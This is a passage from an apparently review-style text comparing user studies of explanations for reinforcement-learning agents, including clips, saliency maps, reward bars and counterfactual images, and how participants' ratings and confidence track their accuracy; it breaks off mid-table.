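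Some of the confusion may come from how the agents played. Towers and colleagues trained them for a fairly short time and saw them make moves that didn't suit their goals. One participant asked of the clips, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?" People mistook the agent whose goal was to lose a life for the one whose goal was to survive 21 times, and made the opposite mistake 19 times. When an agent plays badly, a viewer may describe its behaviour correctly and still get the goal wrong.

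The reward forecast helped people identify only one goal, "lose a life". It is the only goal with negative rewards, so bars below zero are enough to identify it, but people got it right only 51 times out of 101. They rarely chose it for the other agents (24 times out of 299). The forecast seems to have given them no usable information for telling the other three goals apart. When the goal was one of those three and people had correctly avoided "lose a life", they were right in 89 of 275 cases (32%), and guessing among three options would give 33%.

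With the next-action text, people answered "survive" 46% of the time when it was the right answer, and for 98 of the 300 questions about other goals (33%). That 33% is a fairer baseline than the 25% chance level, because it reflects how often people chose "survive" when it was wrong. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe that an agent is trying to stay alive or eat dots.

Towers and colleagues make a stronger claim about the saliency map: people consistently misread it because the features that matter to a neural network differ from those that matter to a human. They infer this from the fact that the most common answer for every goal was wrong. For example, 37 people thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots, and only 16 got it right. Towers and colleagues may be right, but guessing explains the results just as well. A chi-squared test of whether people's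 answers depended on the agent's goal gives a p of about 0.2. If 100 people guessed on four questions each, about 32 would get none right and about 5 would get three or four. With the saliency map, the actual numbers were 33 and 5.

The same test gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the next-action text, so there is no clear evidence that either of these explanations conveyed anything about the goal.

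### Ratings of each explanation

After each kind of explanation, people rated their overall confidence, the ease of the task and their understanding. The averages, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation | Right answers | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
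| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants rated their understanding almost the same with the next-action text as with the clips, although they got about half as many answers right with the text. According to the thesis, 59 of the 100 participants said they had mostly or completely understood with the clips, and the same number said so with the text. The reward forecast came second in accuracy but last in all three ratings.

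People's ratings may partly reflect how easy each explanation was to read. A sentence about the next move is easy to understand, and one participant found this version easier "as I knew the intentions", though the text gave only a move. People commented on the forecast with remarks such as "Hadn't got a clue how to read the charts". Someone who can't read a chart can still notice that the bars point downwards, which would explain why the forecast led to more right answers than expected from its ratings.

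The clips were the best explanation on both measures, so a designer who had only the ratings would still have chosen them. In four of the six pairs of explanations, the one with the higher ratings also had the higher accuracy. The exceptions are the forecast against the text and the forecast against the saliency map. Only the second is a clear reversal, since the forecast's 6-point lead over the text is a little less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance.

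An earlier survey by Towers used only ratings, with different games and saliency maps. People preferred an explanation based on clips to a saliency map 83% of the time. These ratings also agreed with the accuracy scores in the later study. Ratings seem to have been a fair guide to which explanation was best, but not to how much the others helped.

Towers and colleagues also report no correlation between accuracy and people's ratings of ease and understanding. Across the averages for the four explanations, accuracy has a correlation of 0.75 with confidence, 0.63 with ease and 0.43 with understanding. With only four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so these averages are compatible with either a strong relationship or none.

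Comparing people who saw the same kind of explanation is more informative. The thesis gives the accuracy of people at each level of rating, and combining the levels produces this comparison:

| Explanation | Accuracy of people who "mostly" or "completely" understood | Accuracy of people who understood little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 55% (59 people) | 52% (11 people) |
| Reward forecast | 32% (40 people) | 42% (32 people) |
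| Next action | 30% (59 people) | 29% (17 people) |
| Saliency map | 24% (46 people) | 18% (29 people) |

People's claims to understand are a poor guide to how well they did. With the forecast, the people who claimed the least understanding did best, but a 10-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, and a test that short makes any real relationship look weaker.

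Over all 16 questions, Towers finds a correlation of 0.159 between people's average confidence and their accuracy. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.34, so the true value could be zero or moderately positive. Total time spent on the questions correlated with accuracy at 0.325, which is clearly above zero for 100 people, although Towers considers it too weak to show a link. In this study, time predicted accuracy at least as well as confidence did.

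### Confidence in each answer

The most detailed evidence comes from the confidence ratings for individual answers. Few people chose the ends of the scale, so the table below combines "Very Unconfident" with "Unconfident" and "Very Confident" with "Confident". Each cell gives the number of correct answers out of all answers at that confidence level.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
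|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 14 of 37 (38%) | 45 of 92 (49%) | 154 of 271 (57%) |
| Reward forecast | 31 of 88 (35%) | 43 of 132 (33%) | 66 of 180 (37%) |
| Next action | 17 of 51 (33%) | 37 of 129 (29%) | 61 of 220 (28%) |
| Saliency map | 17 of 97 (18%) | 29 of 115 (25%) | 45 of 188 (24%) |
| All | 79 of 273 (29%) | 154 of 468 (33%) | 326 of 859 (38%) |

People felt confident or very confident about 859 of the 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right, compared with 35% of all answers. They did slightly worse when they were neutral or unconfident.

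Towers and colleagues publish the counts but don't calculate discrimination, so the calculation here is this reference's own. Discrimination is how often the right answer has the higher confidence when each right answer is paired with each wrong one. There are 559 right answers (326 confident, 154 neutral and 79 unconfident) and 1,041 wrong ones (533 confident, 314 neutral and 194 unconfident), which make 559 × 1,041 = 581,919 pairs.

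The right answer has the higher confidence in these pairs:

326 × (314 + 194) + 154 × 194 = 195,484

The two answers tie in these:

326 × 533 + 154 × 314 + 79 × 194 = 237,440

So, counting each tie as half:

discrimination = (195,484 + 237,440/2) / 581,919 ≈ 0.54

Doing the same for parts of the table gives:

| Answers | Pairs | Right answer more confident | Ties | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
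| All explanations | 581,919 | 195,484 | 237,440 | 0.54 |
| Clips | 39,831 | 11,815 | 20,455 | 0.55 |
| Other three together | 295,484 | 93,975 | 111,770 | 0.51 |

The overall value, 0.54, is only slightly better than 0.5, which would mean confidence was uninformative. Some of this small advantage comes from differences between the explanations, because people were both more confident and more accurate with the clips. Discrimination falls to 0.52 if each right answer is paired only with wrong answers for the same kind of explanation. Using all five confidence levels instead of three does not change the overall value.

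If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.024 for the clips and 0.017 for the other three together. Only the value for the clips would then be distinguishable from 0.5, and just barely. But each person gave several answers, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat different. Pooling everyone's answers could also hide some insight that individuals have into their own answers.

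Discrimination near 0.5 is unsurprising for the next-action text and the saliency map, because people scored close to chance with them. The clips are a better test of whether people know when they are right, because more than half of the answers were right. If people either recognised the goal or guessed among the four options, they would have to recognise it about 38% of the time to score 53%. If they had felt confident in exactly those cases and unsure in the rest, discrimination would have been about 0.85. It was actually 0.55, so even with the explanation that helped most, people had little idea which of their answers were right.

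The confidence ratings also support the claim that people were overconfident, though more strongly for some explanations than for others. When people were "Very Confident" with the next-action text or the saliency map, they were right in only 21 of 93 cases (23%), so they were clearly overconfident. With the clips, 57% of such answers were right, but people didn't give their confidence as a percentage, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident.

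Towers and colleagues also report that, with the next-action text, accuracy decreased with each step up in confidence. From "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident", accuracy was 56%, 29%, 29%, 30% and 21%. The middle three figures are practically equal, the first comes from only nine answers and the last from 48. Discrimination for this explanation is 0.48, so confidence was uninformative rather than misleading. With the clips, four of the five "Very Unconfident" answers were right, but five answers are too few to draw conclusions about people who feel very unsure.

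### What may have caused the results

The study had no group that saw only the picture. This matters much more for confidence than for accuracy, because the design fixes such a group's expected score at about 25%. Towers and colleagues write that the explanations "caused users to overestimate their goal-predictive abilities", but they did not measure how confident people would have been without an explanation. People who saw only the picture might have been just as sure that the agent was trying to survive.

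It would also be useful to compare the clips with an ordinary video of the agent playing on from the picture in the question. The clips showed people several seconds of behaviour, while the other explanations came with a single still image. The high score for the clips may therefore be due to watching the agent play rather than to searching its past for a similar moment.

Some participants didn't understand the task or the explanations. Participants had to get only one of two introductory questions right to continue, and several later wrote that they had been confused. Some noticed that, according to the next-action text, the agent was about to move into a wall. The survey also had no attention checks after the start. Most people spent between three and six minutes on all 16 questions, or roughly 11 to 22 seconds on each. Random clicking would have lowered the scores and weakened the link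 between confidence and accuracy. It could account for part of the low discrimination, and it is consistent with the correlation between time and accuracy. But it doesn't explain why the same people rated the next-action text almost as highly as the clips and then did much worse with it.

Towers and colleagues would now add attention checks, improve the descriptions, train the agents for longer and ask more questions about each explanation. Asking more questions would most strengthen the comparisons between people, the weakest part of the evidence.

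The ranking of the four explanations also depends on the choice of test. This one measures whether people can identify the agent's long-term goal. The clips and the reward forecast, both of which Towers helped to develop, concern the agent's future, while the next-action text and the saliency map concern a single move. Gyevnar and Towers, who proposed goal identification before this study, expected it to favour explanations that cover more than the current situation. They also suggested using it alongside a test of the agent's next action. The next-action text would rank first on that test without improving anyone's understanding, because it contains the answer.

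## Behaviour summaries, saliency maps and reward bars

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people did best with clips of the agent in a situation like the one in the question. To learn an agent's overall goal, they would need clips from many situations, but much of an agent's play is routine and reveals little about that goal. A behaviour summary picks out a few moments that should reveal more. Researchers have tested such summaries alone, with saliency maps and with reward bars, usually collecting both test scores and participants' ratings. When the two disagreed, it was usually because scores rose while ratings barely changed. Ratings seldom favoured the explanation that produced lower scores.

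### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published the best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, in 2018. It selects the moments at which a wrong move would cost the agent most, going by the agent's own estimates. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in a situation, or state, *s*. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

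I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

One example is the parcel robot that loses 20 points for each close pass. At the entrance to a corridor with three people in it, the direct route is worth −100 and the detour −70. In an empty hall, passing a pillar on the left is worth −40 and passing it on the right is worth −42.

corridor: I = −70 − (−100) = 30

hall: I = −40 − (−42) = 2

A summary with room for one clip would show the corridor, where viewers can see the robot give up time to avoid people. They would learn almost nothing about its objective from a clip of the hall.

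The method calculates this number at every step of many simulated games and keeps the highest-scoring states, along with the steps just before and after each one. Amir and Amir's first summaries had five clips of 40 steps each, from 50 games. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids near-duplicates. It compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old state only if the new one is more important.

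The formula can fail when an agent has many actions. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) used a version of Pac-Man with nine actions, and some of the agents almost never chose certain ones. An agent's estimates for actions it has hardly tried can be arbitrarily low. If the parcel robot had rarely reversed in the hall and estimated the value of doing so at −200, the hall's importance would jump to 160 and the hall would displace the corridor. Huber and colleagues therefore used the gap between the best and second-best actions, which would still be 2 in the hall.

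With either formula, the choice of clips depends on what the agent has learned. An agent that has not learned that a situation is dangerous will give all its actions there similar values. The summary may then leave out the moments that someone looking for faults most needs to see.

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on 88 people in two experiments. Participants compared Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time and chose the better player. They were right more often with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with randomly drawn clips, and they also preferred the HIGHLIGHTS summaries, so their ratings agreed with their scores. However, people can recognise the better player without knowing what either agent is trying to do.

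### Adding saliency maps to summaries

Huber and colleagues asked more directly about agents' objectives. They trained one Pac-Man agent on the game's ordinary score, another only to eat the energy pills (which they call power pills), and a third on the ordinary score plus a large penalty for being caught by a ghost.

The experimenters divided 133 people recruited online into four groups. Two groups watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, and two watched clips drawn at random from the agents' play. One group in each pair also saw a saliency map, shown as a green overlay on the game.

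For each agent, participants described the strategy in their own words and selected the objects that mattered most to it, up to three from a list of six. With the power-pill agent, they gained one point for selecting power pills and one for selecting Pac-Man, whose position was the agents' main source of information. They lost a point for any other object. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the one that scored higher in the game. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. After each task, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 on questions adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.

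| What people watched | Object score, all three agents | Satisfaction after that task | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 3.17 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 0.73 | 3.12 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 3.63 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 2.55 | 3.52 | 71% |

HIGHLIGHTS clips raised both object scores and satisfaction. The effect on scores was clear (p = 0.008 without saliency maps and below 0.001 with them). The evidence for satisfaction is weaker (p = 0.021 and 0.035) because Huber and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values. Still, a designer who chose clips by satisfaction would have picked HIGHLIGHTS, which also gave the higher object scores. When people chose between agents, HIGHLIGHTS clips without maps also raised accuracy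 (p = 0.014), but the difference in satisfaction was no longer significant.

Satisfaction was less informative about the saliency maps. Adding them to random clips halved the object score but left satisfaction almost unchanged. Huber and colleagues used a one-sided test of whether the maps helped (p = 0.965). The equivalent two-sided p is about 0.07, so the maps may have done harm that the satisfaction ratings did not reflect.

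The maps may have helped on other tests. People shown random clips chose the better agent somewhat more often when they also had maps (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS clips, maps raised the score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people wrote that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man. The maps show this directly, but it has more to do with the information the agent uses than with its goal. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people had to name the goal itself, and they scored no better than chance with saliency maps.

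In pilot studies, some viewers misread these maps when an agent had not yet learned which information was important. Its attention was spread over the maze, and they thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

Average confidence hardly differed between the groups. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips without maps were slightly more confident when they analysed the agents' strategies. They had high object scores, but they also gave the most answers without a proper justification, an average of 0.66 per person compared with at most 0.38 in the other groups. This didn't recur when they chose between agents. Huber and colleagues give only group averages for confidence, so we can't tell whether people felt surer of their right answers than their wrong ones.

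### What reward bars add

Reward bars spare viewers some of the inference that clips require, because they show how much each type of reward contributes to an action's value. For the parcel robot:

Q(s, a) = Q_time(s, a) + Q_people(s, a)

A viewer who sees that the direct route scores −60 for people and counts three people in the corridor can work out that the penalty for each close pass is 20 points. The two trips described earlier only narrowed the penalty to between 10 and 30 points.

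To produce the bars, designers train the agent to estimate each type of reward separately, using only rewards of that type. The agent picks the action whose estimates have the highest sum, so the bars show the numbers it used to choose. A saliency map comes from a separate analysis after training and may not faithfully reflect the agent's decisions.

Reward bars show how much reward of each type the agent expects, which depends on both the weights in the reward function and the opportunities to earn each reward, so a tall bar doesn't always mean a large weight. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2023) gave a Pac-Man agent 1 point per dot, 5 per power pill and at least 20 per blue ghost. The agent concentrated on dots because the maze is full of them.

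### Describing an agent and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game they had built. The agent had to attack one of four targets each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. The 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, had never taken a course in AI. A control group saw only the game. Of the other three groups, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars and one also saw both.

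Participants predicted the agent's target for each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did along with their group's explanation, so the explanation could help only with later decisions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its choices. The experimenters scored these descriptions on four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small additions for finer points and deductions for errors.

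People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over the control. The bars probably contributed more than the maps. People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), and the evidence for a similar effect from maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

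The bars also helped some people find a fault in the agent. It predicted that it would lose points for hitting its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes picked targets at random and hit its own side. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars.

The explanations brought no such advantage in prediction. On four decisions, at least 75% of the control group were right, so there was little room for explanations to help. On two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. On three more, the control group did best and people with both explanations did worst. Anderson and colleagues suspect that people with both explanations had too much to take in. This group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other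 three groups combined, and one member complained, "It was confusing all around to figure out the main factor".

The group that described the agent best wasn't the best at predicting what it would do. A person's sense of having understood the agent could not have matched both results. Participants filled in a questionnaire at the end, but Anderson and colleagues report no ratings from it, so the study can't show which score, if either, matched participants' own impressions.

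### Ranking an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues followed the design of Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man study but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. People saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without bars. In one experiment, 127 people judged cars on a simulated motorway, and in another, 159 judged Pac-Man agents.

For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised or that it was indifferent between them. Random guessing among these three answers would give 33% accuracy. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 and their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

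Reward bars improved accuracy in both environments. People who saw bars with randomly chosen moments did better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars (p = 0.017 on the motorway and below 0.001 in Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS videos did better than random videos only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002).

One hard case was a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged it correctly this often:

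| Moments shown | Video only | Still picture with reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

Without bars, people did somewhat worse than guessing. Lane changes may simply be easier to notice in a short video than changes of speed.

Ratings did not rise in line with these gains. On the motorway, confidence and satisfaction were the same in all four groups. In Pac-Man, random videos were the weakest explanation and also had the lowest average satisfaction, at 4.93 compared with 5.34 to 5.39 in the other three groups. But people were about as satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS videos as with reward bars. They answered much more accurately with the bars, yet satisfaction ratings would have given a designer no reason to prefer them.

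There are two reasons for caution. People with bars saw still pictures, while the others saw videos, so the effect of the bars can't be separated from the effect of the format. Some people may have found the bars useful but missed the videos, which would keep their satisfaction ratings flat. The test also suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. For the Pac-Man agents, the experimenters had worked out the right answers partly from the agents' reward estimates, which the bars display, so participants could partly read the answers off the bars. This makes the flat ratings more surprising, but the test scores may exaggerate how well people would understand the agent in other situations.

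### Did these participants combine high confidence with poor performance?

Towers and colleagues cite the study by Septon and colleagues and another on counterfactual images to support their own findings. They write that users in all three studies showed "poor objective performance despite high subjective confidence", and that self-reports had little or no correlation with accuracy. The paper by Septon and colleagues only partly supports this claim.

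Towers and colleagues incorrectly write that people chose the better of two agents. People judged one agent at a time and ranked its rewards. Towers and colleagues are right that confidence was above the middle of the scale in every group. Performance was indeed poor on some questions. For example, only 12% to 31% of people recognised that one Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts slightly more than dots. But performance was not poor throughout, since reward bars raised accuracy significantly in both environments.

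Septon and colleagues also don't report whether people's ratings correlated with their accuracy. They compared groups and found that the more accurate groups were not more confident or more satisfied. This is evidence against using ratings to choose between explanations, but it doesn't show that confident individuals were wrong, or that people felt equally sure of their right and wrong answers.

### Clips of the road not taken

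A follow-up makes it less likely that ratings stayed flat because most participants saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) paired reward bars with clips that show two versions of the same moment. In one, the agent takes its preferred action, and in the other it takes its second choice and then carries on as usual. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes the method in more detail. On the simulated motorway, a second car appears as a red rectangle and separates from the real one over seven steps. The summary shows the four moments where the two versions' expected rewards end up furthest apart.

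Participants again ranked the agents' rewards. In the first study, each of 90 people saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each of 50 people saw bars for one agent, paired clips for another and both together for a third. In both studies, people were most accurate when they saw bars and clips together, but their confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between explanations, even in the second study, where each person could compare all three. A sample of 50 could be too small to detect a small difference in these ratings, but it was large enough to detect the improvement in accuracy.

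### Studies from 2025

More recent experiments show both patterns. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback and then watched how its behaviour had changed. One group saw the change on the game board where they had given the feedback, another on boards chosen for a striking contrast, and a third on random boards. Overall satisfaction was similar, with averages of 4.98, 4.90 and 4.61. The same-board group agreed most strongly that the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

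The group with contrasting boards, however, ended up with the best agents. It was also the only group in which people who let the agent act for them had significantly better agents than people who did not. The same-board group may still have been right about what their explanation showed, because the link between feedback and behaviour is easiest to see on the original board, but that link wasn't what people needed most to judge the agent as a whole.

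Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarized the behaviour of teams in which every agent decides for itself. Their summary lists which agents do which tasks and which tasks must come first. They compared it with separate flow charts for each agent, placed side by side. Twenty people used both and answered six questions about each, such as whether one task always had to come before another. They answered an average of 4.25 questions correctly with the summary and 3.10 with the flow charts (p < 0.01).

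The same people rated both summaries on seven qualities, including understanding and satisfaction. Only completeness was significantly higher for the new summary (p = 0.04), and seven comparisons have roughly a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result even if nothing differs. The experimenters had told participants how many questions they got right with each summary before asking for the ratings, yet participants still didn't rate their understanding clearly higher with the one that had helped them more. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the familiar look of flow charts may have made up for their lack of clarity. With only 20 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference in ratings.

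In a second experiment, 21 people read answers to questions such as when certain robots carry out a task, or why they don't. The new explanations distinguished conditions that must hold from those that may matter, while the alternative listed only the definite ones. Participants then predicted what the robots would do. Their predictions were much more accurate with the new explanations on all three types of question, and all seven ratings were also higher.

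Ratings may have risen in the second experiment but not in the first because the benefit was larger. In the first, the average improvement was about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's two scores, so a fair number of people would have gained little or nothing. In the second, it was between two and three standard deviations, so almost everyone did better. But the two experiments also used different kinds of explanation, and people may find it easier to tell that a written answer is incomplete than that a flow chart is.

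## Explanations of what would have changed the agent's action

A counterfactual explanation, such as a picture of the parcel robot's corridor with fewer people in it, isolates what mattered in one decision, whereas a clip leaves the viewer to work that out. In one experiment with these explanations, people learned more but were less satisfied. In several others, test scores and ratings both seem to have risen.

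### Altering a game image

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Pac-Man agent that doesn't take the quickest route to a pill in the top right corner. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have learned the route. In an altered image without the ghost, the agent heads straight for the pill, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

They produce such images as follows:

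1. They record 400,000 images of the agent's play and label each with the action the agent chose. To get a wide variety of scenes, they replace about a fifth of its moves with random ones, but they leave the scenes with random moves out of the collection.
2. They remove duplicates and keep equal numbers of images for each of the five actions (up, down, left, right and doing nothing).
3. They train two neural networks. The generator takes an image and a target action, such as "right", and redraws the image. The discriminator estimates whether an image is real and which action the agent would choose in it.
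4. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a total penalty: realism + action + 10 × reconstruction. The realism part is large if the discriminator can tell that the image is artificial, and the action part is large if it predicts an action other than the target. For the reconstruction part, the generator converts the altered image back, and any difference from the original adds to the penalty. This discourages unnecessary changes.
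5. They give the trained generator the scene with the ghost and the target "right". Ideally, it returns the same maze without the ghost.

The generator learns from the discriminator's estimate of what the agent would do, not from the agent itself, so the altered image often fails to change the agent's action. When Huber and colleagues fed the images to three Pac-Man agents, the agents chose the target action in 59%, 49% and 46% of cases, compared with 28%, 20% and 20% for an older method by Olson and colleagues. Images picked at random from the balanced collection would lead to the target action about 20% of the time.

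### Higher scores and lower satisfaction

The three agents had different objectives. One had learned from the game's ordinary score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another received rewards only for eating power pills, and the third for every step it survived. For each agent, participants saw five important scenes with the agent's action written above them. A control group of 30 saw only these scenes. The other two groups also had a slider under each scene that blended it into an altered image. The older method produced the altered images for one group of 28 people, and GANterfactual-RL produced them for the other group of 23.

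Participants then chose from a list of six objects up to two that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. They got a point if they chose the object that the agent's reward depended on, either alone or with Pac-Man. Someone who picked one object other than Pac-Man at random for each agent would average 0.6 points out of 3.

The control group, which saw no altered images, averaged 0.80 points, the group with the older images 1.18 and the GANterfactual-RL group 1.65. In one-sided tests, the GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than both the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with the older images (p = 0.038). Huber and colleagues had expected the older images to mislead people, but the group that saw them had a higher average than the control group.

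Part of the improvement may come from how the experimenters excluded participants. They recruited 30 people for each group and removed anyone who never looked at the altered images. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven people this way. The control group lost none because the rule could not apply to it, so it may have kept more careless participants.

The group that saw the new images had learned the most about the agents' objectives, but it was less satisfied than the control group, which had received no explanation. Huber and colleagues report only that it was not more satisfied (p = 0.996), but that test was also one-sided, and its two-sided equivalent is about 0.008, in the direction of lower satisfaction. The group that saw the older images was also less satisfied, with an average rating after the test of 3.20 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for the control group (p = 0.004).

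Some participants complained about visual artefacts in the altered images, which took extra effort to interpret, whereas the control group rated only clean game scenes. Dissatisfied participants also had reason to criticise the quality of the explanations, since about half of the images would not have made the agent do what the caption claimed. They may have judged the images fairly, even if their ratings were a poor measure of how much they had learned. Differences in attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain the low ratings, because the GANterfactual-RL group had the most positive attitude of the three.

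Participants also chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, once to score more points and once to survive longer. The altered images made no significant difference to these choices. Knowing an agent's objective isn't enough to choose well, because people also have to know how that objective affects score and survival. The agent rewarded for surviving lasted about nine times as long as the one trained on the ordinary score, but scored less than half as many points. Huber and colleagues suspect that people expect an agent that lives longer to score more. Satisfaction was again lower with the older images than without any (p = 0.008). It was also lower with the new images, though that difference was less clear.

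### Changes that the agent could bring about

An altered image may show a scene the agent could never reach, since an agent can't make a ghost disappear. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) instead searches for a short series of moves that leads from the present scene to one in which the agent would choose the target action. It favors moves the agent would be likely to make, and scenes in which the agent would still choose the target action despite random changes along the way.

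The RACCER paper tested its method in a small grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block the shot, and the agent can walk around them or chop them down. The agent chose the target action in every scene that RACCER found, compared with 58% of the scenes from GANterfactual-RL. RACCER found no suitable scene in about a quarter of cases, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take the target action there.

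In the user study, 63 people saw explanations from RACCER and 58 saw explanations from GANterfactual-RL. Everyone studied ten scenes for each of two agents, then predicted the agents' actions in new scenes without explanations. The RACCER group got 76.19% right and the other group 70.94% (p = 0.0185, one-sided). Every participant saw explanations while studying, so the result doesn't show how much either method helped.

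One agent took longer routes to avoid the high cost of chopping down walls, and the other accepted the cost to finish sooner. Participants had to say which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, which was not a significant difference. Neither group did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. People could predict most of the agents' moves without having worked out how their objectives differed.

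Ratings agreed with the prediction scores but not with this second test. People found RACCER's explanations more useful for understanding the agent (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.0190), but how actionable, reliable or trustworthy they seemed did not differ significantly. The higher usefulness ratings were not a sign that people understood the agents' priorities.

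### Explanations that may have raised both measures

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to explain what an agent would have encountered if it had acted differently. Alongside the agent, the researchers train a separate network for each source of reward to estimate how strongly that source influences the agent at each location. When a user asks why the agent went up instead of down, the program simulates both routes and compares these influences. The user then reads, for example, that the route down passes "dangerous blue obstacles" and that "going up feels safer".

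In their study, 81 people predicted three times whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. Certain coloured shapes were dangerous, but nobody told the participants which. The experimenters chose the dangerous shape only after the first prediction, so that this prediction was always wrong and everyone had something to learn. Only the other two predictions counted:

| Explanation | Both predictions right |
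|---|---|
| Text about dangers and goals on each route | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Average expected reward for each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heatmap of expected rewards | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The text led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, but not significantly better ones than the heatmap or the average rewards. Alabdulkarim and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the text outperformed other standard types of explanation.

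Participants rated the text significantly higher than the heatmap for understanding (4.38 versus 3.00 out of 5), satisfaction (3.71 versus 2.63) and completeness (3.62 versus 2.42). They rated it significantly higher than the average rewards only for understanding. The text had the highest average on every rating except trust. Accuracy scores and ratings thus mostly point in the same direction, but no two groups differed significantly on both, because the text's clear gain in accuracy was over no explanation and its clear gains in ratings were over the other explanations.

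In the same study, nearly nine in ten of the participants whose written comments showed they found the explanation useful got both predictions right, a significantly higher share than among the rest. But participants learned the correct answer after each prediction, so those who had done well knew that they had when they judged the explanation.

The evidence from goal recognition is weaker. Here a program watches an agent and estimates the probability of each goal it might have, and the explanation gives reasons for the program's estimate. Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, calculate a weight of evidence after each of the agent's moves:

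weight = log(probability of the favoured goal / probability of another goal)

If a move leaves the favoured goal twice as probable as the other, the weight is log 2 ≈ 0.69. An explanation of why the program favours a goal cites the move with the highest weight. An explanation of why it doesn't favour another goal cites the move with the lowest weight and adds what the agent would have done instead if it had been pursuing the other goal.

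Sixty people watched clips of a player pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban and predicted where the boxes were going. All of them saw the program's output, and half also saw explanations. People who saw explanations made better predictions, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). They also rated the program as more reliable (p = 0.04) and safer (p = 0.02), but their ratings for confidence in it (p = 0.12) and its predictability (p = 0.18) were not significantly higher.

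Only the group with explanations rated its satisfaction, so its averages of 86 to 89 out of 100 can't be compared with ratings from people who had no explanations. A longer version of the work, *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), reports 65 valid responses and a p-value of 0.03 for prediction. Its satisfaction averages match the shorter version's to two decimal places, so the two papers probably share most of their data and shouldn't count as two successful experiments.

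The strongest case for both measures rising comes from Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They trained agents to make coffee in a game world, then changed something in that world so that the agents failed or took detours. Seventy people watched a video of each of four such cases, studied four snapshots and tried to identify the change by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess would be right 1 time in 16, or about 6%.

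For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of the scene the agent would have needed in order to choose the right action. To make it, Singh and colleagues trained a network on recordings played backwards, which taught it to infer an earlier scene from an action and its result. The share of right answers was:

| What had changed | With expected scene | Without |
|---|---|---|
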